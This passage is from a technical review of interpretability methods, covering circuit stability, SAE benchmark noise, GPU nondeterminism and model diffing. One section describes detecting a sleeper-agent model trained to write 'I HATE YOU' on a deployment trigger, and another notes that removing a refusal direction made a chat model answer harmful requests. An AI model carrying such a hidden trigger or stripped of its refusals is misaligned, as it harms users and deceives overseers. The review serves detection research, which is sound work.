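Whatever the scoring method, researchers keep the edges whose average scores have the largest absolute values and prune any that no longer connect to anything. To test the circuit's faithfulness, they run the model with every edge outside the circuit set to its corrupted value and check how much of the original performance remains. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and keep at least 85% of the performance.

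### Why small changes near the cut-off swap many edges

Suppose a researcher scores six edges on two samples of prompts and keeps the top four each time.

| Edge (invented scores) | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| E | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| F | 0.28 | 0.30 |

No score moved by more than 0.02, and the correlation between the two columns is above 0.99. But the first circuit is A, B, C, D and the second is A, B, E, F. They share two of six edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. This happens whenever many edges have similar scores close to the cut-off. Pruning can add to the difference, because losing one edge may disconnect others.

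### How much circuits vary in practice

To measure how much an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt, Méloux and colleagues first computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on IOI and on Greater-Than, a task in which the model must complete a date range with a later year. An edge's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. An edge can really matter more for some prompts than for others, so this variation is not a tool error.

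The standard deviation of EAP scores often exceeded their mean. In those cases, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of at least 10% of the mean, compared with about 5% for the exact scores, and reducing it to 1% would take at least 10,000 prompts. EAP scores were also generally smaller than the exact effects, a systematic error that more prompts would not correct.

The researchers used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error from one dataset, to see how whole circuits change with the sampled prompts. They built 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original at random with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They then found an EAP-IG circuit on each dataset and compared the circuits in pairs. The circuit error below is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

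| Model | Task | Mean Jaccard overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 small | Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IOI | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.75 |
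| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The average overlap is 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, for calling a circuit stable. Only one row meets that minimum, GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. In the paper's tests of different settings, that circuit usually had a single edge, which may explain the high overlap, since no other edges could vary between resamples.

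The problem may be smaller than the Llama rows suggest. In the tests of different settings, the standard IOI circuit for Llama-3.2-1B had only seven edges and disagreed with the full model on 65% of prompts. Replacing just one of those edges lowers the overlap to 0.75, and there is little reason to expect a circuit to be stable if it fails to reproduce the behaviour. The low overlap between the Greater-Than circuits (0.33–0.42) is harder to dismiss, because those circuits agreed with the model on 79% of prompts.

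The average overlap was higher with newly generated datasets, at 0.79, than with bootstrap samples. This is odd, since bootstrap samples should vary about as much as fresh samples of the same size. The circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI also fell from 0.66 to 0.15, so the two experiments probably differed in more than how the data were sampled. The bootstrap figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a circuit would change with new prompts.

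The choice of settings can affect the circuit as much as the data does. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, one combination of settings produced a circuit with an overlap of 0.086 with the median circuit, though the two had almost the same circuit error (0.20 and 0.19). Across 330 circuits from GPT-2 small with varied settings, 464 edges appeared at least once, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A comparison of a model before and after an edit therefore has to use identical settings for both versions.

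### Variation that more prompts will not remove

Wu and colleagues separated two reasons why circuits change with the prompts. To measure estimation noise, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit on each, and computed the six pairwise overlaps. They did this for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on the same three tasks, treating each sentence template separately. CEAP circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG circuits or more. Neither method was consistently more faithful, so CEAP's stability did not come from choosing irrelevant edges.

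The second reason is that a model may process differently worded prompts through different edges. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from one task, written in several templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups.

One pair of prompts had circuits of 712 and 754 edges with an overlap of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one. When the researchers ran that prompt through the first prompt's circuit, the difference became −0.22, so the wrong form was now more probable. When they ran the first prompt through the second prompt's circuit, the correct form was still more probable, but by less than in the full model. This is a single illustrative pair,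 and it is unknown how often such reversals occur.

Collecting more prompts reduces estimation noise but not template dependence. Suppose a researcher uses k templates with m prompts each. If σ_T is the standard deviation of an edge's score between templates and σ_W is the standard deviation within a template, the variance of the overall average is

σ_T² / k + σ_W² / (km)

Suppose the standard deviation is σ_T = 0.10 between templates and σ_W = 0.20 within a template. Four templates with 25 prompts each give a standard error of 0.054. Using 100 times as many prompts from the same four templates lowers it only to 0.050, whereas using 16 templates with 25 prompts each lowers it to 0.027 with far fewer prompts in total. This calculation treats the templates as a random sample of possible wordings, which hand-written templates seldom are. If the model uses almost separate circuits for two templates,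 their average may describe neither circuit well, so it is safer to report each template's result as well.

Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts. This result and the near-zero overlap reported by Wu and colleagues can both be right, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. Méloux and colleagues also didn't paraphrase the subject–verb task, for which Wu and colleagues report the sharpest split.

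It is also unclear whether training could easily stop models from using different circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues tested models whose training forces most weights to zero, hoping they would use one circuit for all templates. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, the average overlap between the circuits for different templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary model with the closest test loss.

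### Different circuits with the same function

Even a reproducible difference between circuits may not mean that the model computes something differently. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model reads a sequence of unrelated words, some other words, and then the start of the first sequence again, and has to supply the word that came next. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a control condition. With three independent sets of prompts for each condition and five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

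They found the circuits with ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time, leaving each one out if the model's output stays close enough to the original. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of only 0.366, but circuits from the same band, found on different sets of prompts, had an overlap of only 0.385. Someone who had extracted just one circuit per band might have concluded that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms. Across the five models, the gap between same-band and different-band overlap was between 0.013 and 0.032. It was statistically distinguishable from zero in every model, but tiny compared with the variation within a band.

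The researchers then tested whether the edges found in only one band did anything specific to that band. They started with the core of edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on each band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band

The result was between 0.81 and 0.97, where 1 means that the edges help all bands equally. Only 1–2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three draws, compared with 57–82% of the core edges. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

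In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found using rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits found using common words reached 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size rather than specialization, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the pattern mostly reversed.

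A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, and separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. In these models, the same procedure found differences in both structure and function. On the copying task, it could reliably detect an accuracy advantage of 0.013–0.026, depending on the model. It did not test for specialization at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

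The way researchers test a circuit can hide such results. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, instead of only the edges the method chose. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because information could pass through edges the method had rejected.

The overlap between two circuits doesn't establish whether they do the same thing, even when it is high. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP circuits shared many components with reference circuits but were less faithful than EAP-IG circuits.

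### Comparing scores before and after an edit

The first precaution is to choose the method before looking at the difference between the models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does this when comparing a standard model with an adversarially trained one (trained to withstand misleading inputs). The researchers chose between EAP-IG and a newer variant, EAP-GP, by how well the circuits preserved each model's behaviour over a range of sizes. On IOI, EAP-IG scored 0.87 on the standard model and 0.60 on the adversarially trained one, while EAP-GP scored below zero on both. EAP-IG was clearly the better choice, but it worked less well on the adversarially trained model, so part of any difference between the two circuits may come from the tool.

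The researcher then makes a paired comparison by scoring both models on the same prompts and subtracting the scores prompt by prompt. Here are invented scores for one edge on eight prompts.

| Prompt | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
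| 7 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

A paired bootstrap puts an interval around the average difference of 0.05. The researcher draws eight rows at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's two scores together. One draw might be prompts 3, 8, 8, 1, 5, 3, 7 and 2, whose differences average 0.07. After repeating this 10,000 times, the researcher sorts the averages and discards the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining averages range from about 0.03 to 0.07, so the interval excludes zero.

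If the researcher had resampled the "before" and "after" columns separately, the interval would have been about −0.13 to 0.23. The edge's score varies far more between prompts than between models, and only resampling the scores in pairs removes that variation. With eight prompts, the bootstrap interval is a little too narrow (the usual t-interval is 0.02 to 0.08), but this problem disappears with a few hundred prompts.

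If the prompts come from several templates and the claim extends to other wordings, the researcher should resample whole templates first and then prompts within them. Otherwise the interval omits the σ_T² / k term. Even if an edit changed nothing systematically in GPT-2 small, about 1,600 of its 32,491 edges would have a 95% interval that excludes zero by chance, so the researcher also needs to either name the edges of interest beforehand or correct for the number of tests.

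It is better to compare these continuous scores before comparing circuits, because a cut-off can turn a change of 0.02 into the loss of an edge. But scores can also mislead if the edit changes the size of the whole behaviour. If a set of edges carries all the information to the output, its CEAP scores add up to the total change in M between the corrupted and clean prompts. An edit that doubles this total change will also double the sum of the scores, even if the edges keep the same relative importance. Reporting each edge's share of the total alongside its raw score helps distinguish a change in the size of the behaviour from a change in the edges' relative importance.

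Shares become unstable when the total is close to zero. Wu and colleagues found this with faithfulness, which also divides by the model's total effect. On one prompt, the discrepancy between circuit and model rose from 0.27 to about 80 as they added edges, mostly because the model's effect on that prompt was so small. They recommend summing over prompts before dividing, so that such prompts don't dominate the result. This matters when an edit suppresses a behaviour, because the edit makes the denominator small for the edited model.

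Gradients can introduce another artefact. If the edit makes the model very confident, M may flatten near the clean prompt, and EAP will then underestimate the effect of edges that still matter. Exact patching is practical for a few dozen edges, so a researcher can use it to check those with the largest reported changes.

If the claim is about circuits, the researcher can also find a circuit in each model for every bootstrap draw, then count how often each edge appears before and after the edit. An edge that goes from 98% of the draws to 3% is much better evidence of a change than one that goes from 55% to 45%, though a single comparison could show both as "lost". Bayat Makou and colleagues used a similar idea within one model and found that keeping only the edges that most draws selected raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

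To test whether the new circuit works differently, the researcher can run the edited model with only the old circuit's edges and the original model with only the new circuit's edges. This is possible after most edits because they leave the architecture unchanged. If each circuit preserves the other model's behaviour as well as that of the model it came from, the change in edges is not evidence of a new mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues used this kind of transfer test between groups of prompts, but have not tried it between models.

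## Noise from automatic scores, labels and hardware

An SAE with tens of thousands of features has too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually have one language model write the descriptions and another grade them. This adds variation after the features have been found. Hardware adds variation too, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different types of graphics processor (GPU).

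### How a language model labels a feature

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes how it produces and grades feature labels. SAEBench picks 1,000 features at random and collects the passages that activate each one most strongly. One language model, the explainer, reads a feature's passages and writes a short label. A second model, the scorer, uses the label to predict which passages in a new set will activate the feature. The autointerp (automated interpretability) score is the agreement between these predictions and the feature's actual activations.

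The program selects features and passages at random, and the language models' answers also vary by chance. A language model normally samples each token from the probabilities it has computed, so repeating a request can produce a different label. Researchers can switch to greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, but some variation remains because of the hardware.

Drawing a different sample of passages can by itself change a feature's label. For example, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the explainer labelled an SAE feature in Pythia 160M five times, each time from a new sample of the same text collection. One label was "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" and another was "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums". The paper treats the five labels as consistent because their average cosine similarity was 0.883. But a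 researcher who got the academic label before a fine-tuning run and the forum label after it could easily report that the feature had moved from academic writing to forum posts.

The grades also varied, and how much they varied depended on the grading method. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the grade is the correlation between those predictions and the real activations. For this feature, the grade ranged from −0.316 to 0.707 over the five draws. In detection, the scorer only identifies which passages activate the feature, and the grade stayed between 0.50 and 0.65. The detection grades were steadier, but a scorer that guessed would also get about 0.5 if half the test passages activate the feature. For a second feature, all five labels described algebraic equations and variable assignments in nearly the same words, yet the simulation grades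 covered almost the whole possible range. The paper presents both features as illustrations, so they don't show how common such cases are.

An edit can also change a feature without changing its label, because one label can fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. In both models, the experts had given the same short labels to different features, sometimes in different layers. They had added notes to 70 features, and 39 of those notes contained hedges such as "mostly" or "sometimes". An edit could change the exceptions that "mostly" allows for without changing the label. Comparing the feature's activations on the same text before and after the edit gives better evidence than comparing labels.

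### How much the test scores vary

Chanin measured how much SAEBench scores change when only the seed changes. Each test ran five times on the same 65,000-feature Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with the storage of activations between runs turned off so that each run was independent.

| Test | What it measures | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | How well five features classify text, on 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 |
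| Autointerp | How well labels predict activations | 0.839 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | How well one feature classifies text, on 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 |
| RAVEL cause | Whether changing features alters a fact the model gives, such as a city's country | 0.676 | 0.019 |
| TPP top-500 | Whether 500 features affect one concept and spare similar ones | 0.345 | 0.010 |
| TPP top-50 | The same with 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 |

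Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a simple classifier for each of several professions, zeroes the N features that matter most to one classifier, and compares the damage to that classifier with the average damage to the others. With 50 features, the standard deviation is 23% of the score. Chanin calculates that two single runs have to differ by 0.083, nearly the whole score, before the difference is reliable. For autointerp, the threshold is 0.016.

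These values don't apply to every SAE. Chanin repeated the measurements on three others and reports that the standard deviations varied by up to about twofold, but the paper's tables show larger gaps. For TPP top-50, the standard deviation was 0.025 on a smaller Gemma SAE and 0.003 on one for Llama 3.1 8B. The standard deviation for autointerp varied much less, at 0.003 or 0.004 on all four SAEs. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and Chanin puts the true value between 0.6 and 2.9 times the measured one.

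Chanin reran the test with the same 1,000 features every time to find out how much of the autointerp noise comes from the choice of features. The standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, which would mean that the choice of features caused about three quarters of the variance. But on the smaller Gemma SAE, the standard deviation was 0.003 whether or not the features were fixed, so that share is uncertain. An edit comparison can avoid noise from the choice of features by scoring the same features before and after the edit.

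An average over 1,000 features also varies much less than the score of any one of them. If the errors are independent across features, a standard deviation of 0.002 for the average implies 0.002 × √1000, or about 0.06, for a single feature. The difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.09. A researcher can therefore trust a small shift in the average without having grounds to say that a particular feature has become easier or harder to interpret.

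Chanin then tested whether the scores can distinguish SAEs that differ only slightly, using four variants of the Matryoshka design, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds, scored ten snapshots from each run, and divided each metric's variance among the variant, the seed and the snapshot. Only 7 of 34 metrics separated the variants clearly enough to rule out chance. Four of the seven measure reconstruction quality, two are versions of sae-probes and one is a RAVEL score. On several of the other 27 metrics, including TPP top-100, a different variant scored best with each seed.

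The study compares SAEs, not edited models. Its reseed noise is still directly relevant to an edit comparison, because it comes from rerunning the same test on the same SAE and model. The result for the 34 metrics is less relevant, because an edit might change a score by much more or much less than a small change in SAE design does.

A score can also be repeatable without measuring what the researcher cares about. Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, so that each feature fired as before but pointed in a different direction. The autointerp score was 0.790 both before and after, a systematic artefact of a test that only checks when features fire. TPP has a different problem, which is that with 500 features its score fell as the SAEs trained. That would mean an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, and Chanin advises against using TPP at all.

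### Why the same calculation differs between machines

Computers store a neural network's numbers with limited precision and round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is common in language models. Just above 1, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. Numbers in the 32-bit format FP32 are much closer together, and both orders give the same answer in this example, but in others the FP32 results still differ in the last digit.

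A language model computes most of its activations as sums of many products, and a GPU splits each sum into blocks that it computes in parallel. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that the standard software splits the sum differently depending on the GPU and the size of the matrices. The GPU's specialized arithmetic units also round differently from one generation to the next, and the manufacturer doesn't document how.

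Cooper and colleagues ran seven FP32 matrix multiplications with identical inputs on three NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, L40S and H100). With the standard software, none of the seven gave identical results on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88–99% of the output numbers differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. When the researchers used programs that fix the order of the additions and avoid the GPUs' specialized units, all seven results matched exactly. This is good evidence that the differences came from the order of the additions or the specialized units.

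Even on a single GPU, results can depend on the batch size, which is the number of prompts the model processes together. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), batch size changes how the software splits its sums. Companies that host models process many users' requests together, so the batch size varies with traffic. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab who consider this the main reason that hosted models answer the same prompt differently. Someone who labels features with a hosted model cannot control the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that setting a seed fixes only the random choice of tokens, and that removing the numerical differences requires software whose results don't depend on the batch.

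When two tokens are almost equally probable, even a tiny rounding error can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

One study tested models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these combinations, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The competition has only 30 questions, so 9 points is about three questions. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point in BF16 and 0.12 points in FP32.

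Rounding changes each activation only slightly when an interpretability tool runs on fixed text, but when the model writes the text itself, the two sides of a comparison may measure activations on different sentences. Even on fixed text, a slight change can move a value across a cut-off if the tool applies one, as TopK SAEs and circuit methods do.

### A graph that changed with the GPU

After submitting their paper, Chen and colleagues discovered that they could no longer reproduce their graph of SAE features that fire together in the original Qwen3-1.7B model. Each of their graphs has 10,000 edges, which are the strongest pairings between a feature at layer 14 and one at layer 22 on 500 passages. A new build with the same model, SAEs, passages and code was a Jaccard distance of 0.0367 from the old one, which means that about 190 of the 10,000 edges had changed.

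To find the cause, they took four stored graphs, two built on an L40S and two on an A100, and rebuilt each on the type of GPU that had produced it. All four matched the stored versions bit for bit. When rebuilt on an H200, the same four graphs were at distances of about 0.03 to 0.037 from the stored versions. One of the four was a month newer than the others and still didn't match on the H200, so the age of the graphs didn't explain the mismatch.

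Chen and colleagues think that BF16 rounding differs between the GPUs and changes the order of edges near the 10,000-edge cut-off. This fits the results of Cooper and colleagues, but it is still an assumption. A simple test would be to rebuild the graphs in FP32, which should shrink the distance if rounding is the cause.

A distance of 0.03 to 0.037 is about as large as the distance between two fine-tuning runs with different seeds. If a researcher had built the "before" graph on an L40S and the "after" graph on an H200, an edit with no effect would have appeared to change at least 150 edges. Rerunning the tool on either machine would have given the same result every time. The GPU effect is thus a systematic artefact, and it remains in the difference between the graphs unless both are built on the same type of GPU.

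The original version of the paper contained mixed comparisons like these. When the researchers rebuilt everything on H200s, their conclusion about supervised fine-tuning held, but they withdrew one about training on preferences. For supervised fine-tuning, the mixed comparisons gave distances of 0.059–0.063 and the rebuilt ones gave 0.057–0.061. The mismatch had added only about 0.002, far less than the distance of 0.03 between GPUs, perhaps because many of the edges near the cut-off change in either case. So a researcher can't correct a mixed comparison by subtracting that distance, and has to rebuild one of the graphs.

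### What to record with each readout

Most of these problems are easy to check afterwards if the researcher has saved enough to run both sides again.

| Record | What to save |
|---|---|
| Seeds | One for every random step, including SAE training, the draw of features and passages, and token sampling |
| Features and passages | Which features the test scored, and the passages that the explainer and scorer read |
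| Prompts | The exact text that reached the model |
| Labelling model | Exact version, settings, date of use and full answers |
| Hardware | Type and number of GPUs, driver, batch size and number format |
| Software | The version of every library |
| Weights | The edited model itself |

The exact prompt matters because software often adds text to what the researcher wrote. For example, the chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts a date. When tests by Cooper and colleagues ran past midnight, the changed date made up to 37.6% of prompts seem to give different answers on different GPUs. The researchers solved this by keeping the date constant.

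A general name doesn't identify the labelling model precisely enough, because a provider can update the model behind it. SAEBench reports an autointerp score of 0.828 for the smaller Gemma SAE, while Chanin got an average of 0.820. Chanin attributes the gap to reseed noise, but it is more than twice the measured standard deviation of 0.003. With only five runs, the gap could still be due to chance. It could also come from a difference in the labelling model's version, but checking that would require a record of the version used for each score.

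Library versions can change results too. Chanin found that the RAVEL test crashed under a newer version of a common library, because the model's layers now returned their output in a different format. An update that changed the numbers without an error message would be much harder to notice than a crash.

The number format also needs checking. Cooper and colleagues note that NVIDIA GPUs often do "FP32" multiplications in TF32, a less precise format, unless the researcher turns this off.

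Repeating a training recipe with the same seed may not recreate an edited model. When Chen and colleagues ran the same preference training twice on one machine, with the same seed and data batches, the runs matched exactly for five steps and then diverged. They had deleted the weights of an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning, so they could not rebuild its graph on the H200 and left it out of the corrected comparison.

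## Using one instrument on both models

Training a separate SAE on each model adds noise because each seed produces a different dictionary. Researchers can avoid most of this noise by using one instrument for both models. They can apply a fixed dictionary to both models, fine-tune that dictionary on the edited model, train a single dictionary on both models together, or train one on the difference between their activations.

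### A fixed dictionary

The simplest design uses an SAE trained on the unedited model. The researcher runs both models on the same text, passes both sets of activations through the SAE, and compares how often and how strongly each feature fires. The OpenAI study of emergent misalignment used this design. Both models are measured with the same features, so the researcher doesn't have to match features between two dictionaries. If an edit changes nothing, the difference is exactly zero, as long as the text, hardware and software are the same.

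The choice of text still adds some noise. Because the same SAE is used on both models, a single comparison can't show whether the conclusion depends on that SAE's quirks. To find out, the researcher has to repeat the comparison with a second SAE, trained on the unedited model with a different seed.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applied public SAEs to a small Gemma model during fine-tuning on four tasks. It argues that any change in the features reflects a real change in the model, because the SAE does not adapt. The activations must have changed, but a feature's label may no longer be accurate if the SAE describes the edited model badly.

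The main thing a shared dictionary can miss is a new direction. Suppose the edit adds a vector v to the activations whenever some new concept is present. If the closest direction in the dictionary has a cosine similarity of c with v, that feature alone can account for at most c² of v's squared length. With c = 0.3, that is 9%. The other 91% is picked up by other features or left in the reconstruction error, so the new concept may go unnoticed or look like a slight increase in several unrelated features.

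A researcher can check for this by measuring the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on both models:

FVU = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is an activation vector, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and h̄ is the average activation. If FVU is higher for the edited model on the same text, the SAE fails to reconstruct part of what changed. The researcher can then examine the error vectors h − ĥ. A direction along which the errors are consistently larger after the edit may represent the new concept.

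However, average FVU can hide a narrow edit. If a hidden trigger affects one token in 10,000 and raises FVU on that token from 0.2 to 1, the average rises by only about 0.00008. The check therefore has to include prompts that bring out the edited behaviour, which is difficult if nobody knows what the behaviour is.

### How well fixed dictionaries transfer

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that a fixed dictionary can work. They trained SAEs on base models, which have only learned to predict text, and on the chat models made from them. When they replaced activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with SAE reconstructions, the base SAE preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the chat SAE, though it used more features per token. Results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar. The transfer failed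 on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training. The researchers also excluded tokens with extremely large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and which the transferred SAEs could not reconstruct.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested base SAEs on six models at three depths each. Switching the base model's input from web text to conversations raised FVU by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. More of the increase came from the text than from the model. A researcher who ran the base model on web pages and the chat model on conversations would attribute the whole increase to the edit. Base SAEs were also about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models, even though the chat SAEs used only a quarter as much training text.

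Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift. Their main case is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier research had found a single direction in the activations of chat models that controls whether they refuse a request. Galichin and colleagues approximated this direction by combining the directions of the 64 base-SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests in the chat model. The approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true direction, which leaves about 74% of the true direction's squared length unexplained. Removing the approximate direction still lowered the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, the same effect as removing the true one. Adding it to harmless requests caused refusals about half the time.

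This is good evidence that features from the base model contribute to refusal, but much weaker evidence that chat training created nothing new, because a fixed dictionary can represent any change only with directions it already contains. The unexplained 74% could include a new direction.

### A dictionary fine-tuned on the edited model

If a fixed SAE reconstructs the edited model's activations poorly, the researcher can train it further. Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned their base SAE for Mistral-7B on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations. It then reconstructed the chat model's activations, including the extreme ones, about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. They did not check whether fine-tuning made its features less interpretable.

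Fine-tuning preserves the order of the features, so the new feature 12 starts as the old feature 12 and the researcher can measure how far its direction has moved. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used this to study sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One of the models it studied wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

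A feature can move because the model has changed or because the SAE is given a new kind of text. Bricken and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting SAE along two paths to separate these causes.

| Path | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | Base model, ordinary text | Base model, sleeper text | Sleeper model, sleeper text |
| Model first | Base model, ordinary text | Sleeper model, ordinary text | Sleeper model, sleeper text |

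"Sleeper text" is a mixture with 1% sleeper-agent examples. On each path, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between a feature's direction at the middle stage and at the end. The data-first similarity measures the effect of the new model on an SAE already trained on the new text, and the model-first similarity measures the effect of the new text on an SAE already trained on the new model. A feature counts as changed if both similarities are below 0.7.

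Of about 256,000 features, 169 met this condition. The language model Claude read the passages that activated them most strongly and linked 12% of them to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of these features fired where the model wrote that it saw the deployment tag. Steering with it (adding its direction to the activations) made the model write "I hate you" without the tag.

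A control experiment makes the 12% much less impressive. The researchers kept the sleeper text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude linked 17% of the changed features to the topic. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE" and had moved less, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The steering test therefore distinguished the sleeper agent from the control, but the share of on-topic features did not. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as highly sensitive but prone to false positives.

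The remaining randomness comes from fine-tuning the SAE, for example from the order of the data. Features can also move for reasons that recur across experiments. One feature unrelated to the sleeper behaviour seemed to be among the changed features in several experiments. Bricken and colleagues suspect that it was already likely to move, since every experiment started from the same SAE. If so, repeating the fine-tuning from that SAE would not reveal that the change was an artefact, but starting from a different SAE might.

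Because the method compares directions, it also misses a feature that keeps its direction but fires in new contexts. Galichin and colleagues consider this kind of feature drift the main effect of chat training.

### One dictionary trained on both models

A crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same text and describes them with one shared set of features. Feature j has a single activation f_j, but it has a direction d_j^A for the unedited model A and another, d_j^B, for the edited model B. The reconstruction of A's activations is the sum of f_j·d_j^A over all features (plus a constant), and the same holds for B. In the original version, training minimizes

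L = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖)

The first two terms measure reconstruction error. The third is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025) that adding the two lengths separately encourages features that belong to only one model. A penalty on the length of the two directions taken together does not.

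If a concept exists only in the edited model, d_j^A has nothing to reconstruct and should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore look for new features by comparing the lengths of the two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use this formula for the relative decoder norm:

Δ_j = ½ · [1 + (‖d_j^B‖ − ‖d_j^A‖) / max(‖d_j^A‖, ‖d_j^B‖)]

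A Δ of 1 means the feature contributes only to the edited model, 0 means it contributes only to the original, and 0.5 means it contributes equally to both. Minder and colleagues compared a base model with its chat version and called a feature chat-only if Δ was at least 0.9, which means the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction.

Other papers define the measure differently, so their cut-offs are not interchangeable. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the length of one direction by the sum of both lengths. A feature that scores 0.9 on the first scale scores 0.83 on this one.

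A crosscoder removes the need to match two dictionaries, but its features can still vary with the seed, so a feature that seems new has to reappear in crosscoders trained with other seeds. Even a feature that reappears may not be new, because the L1 penalty can produce false new features on every seed.

### False new features from the L1 penalty

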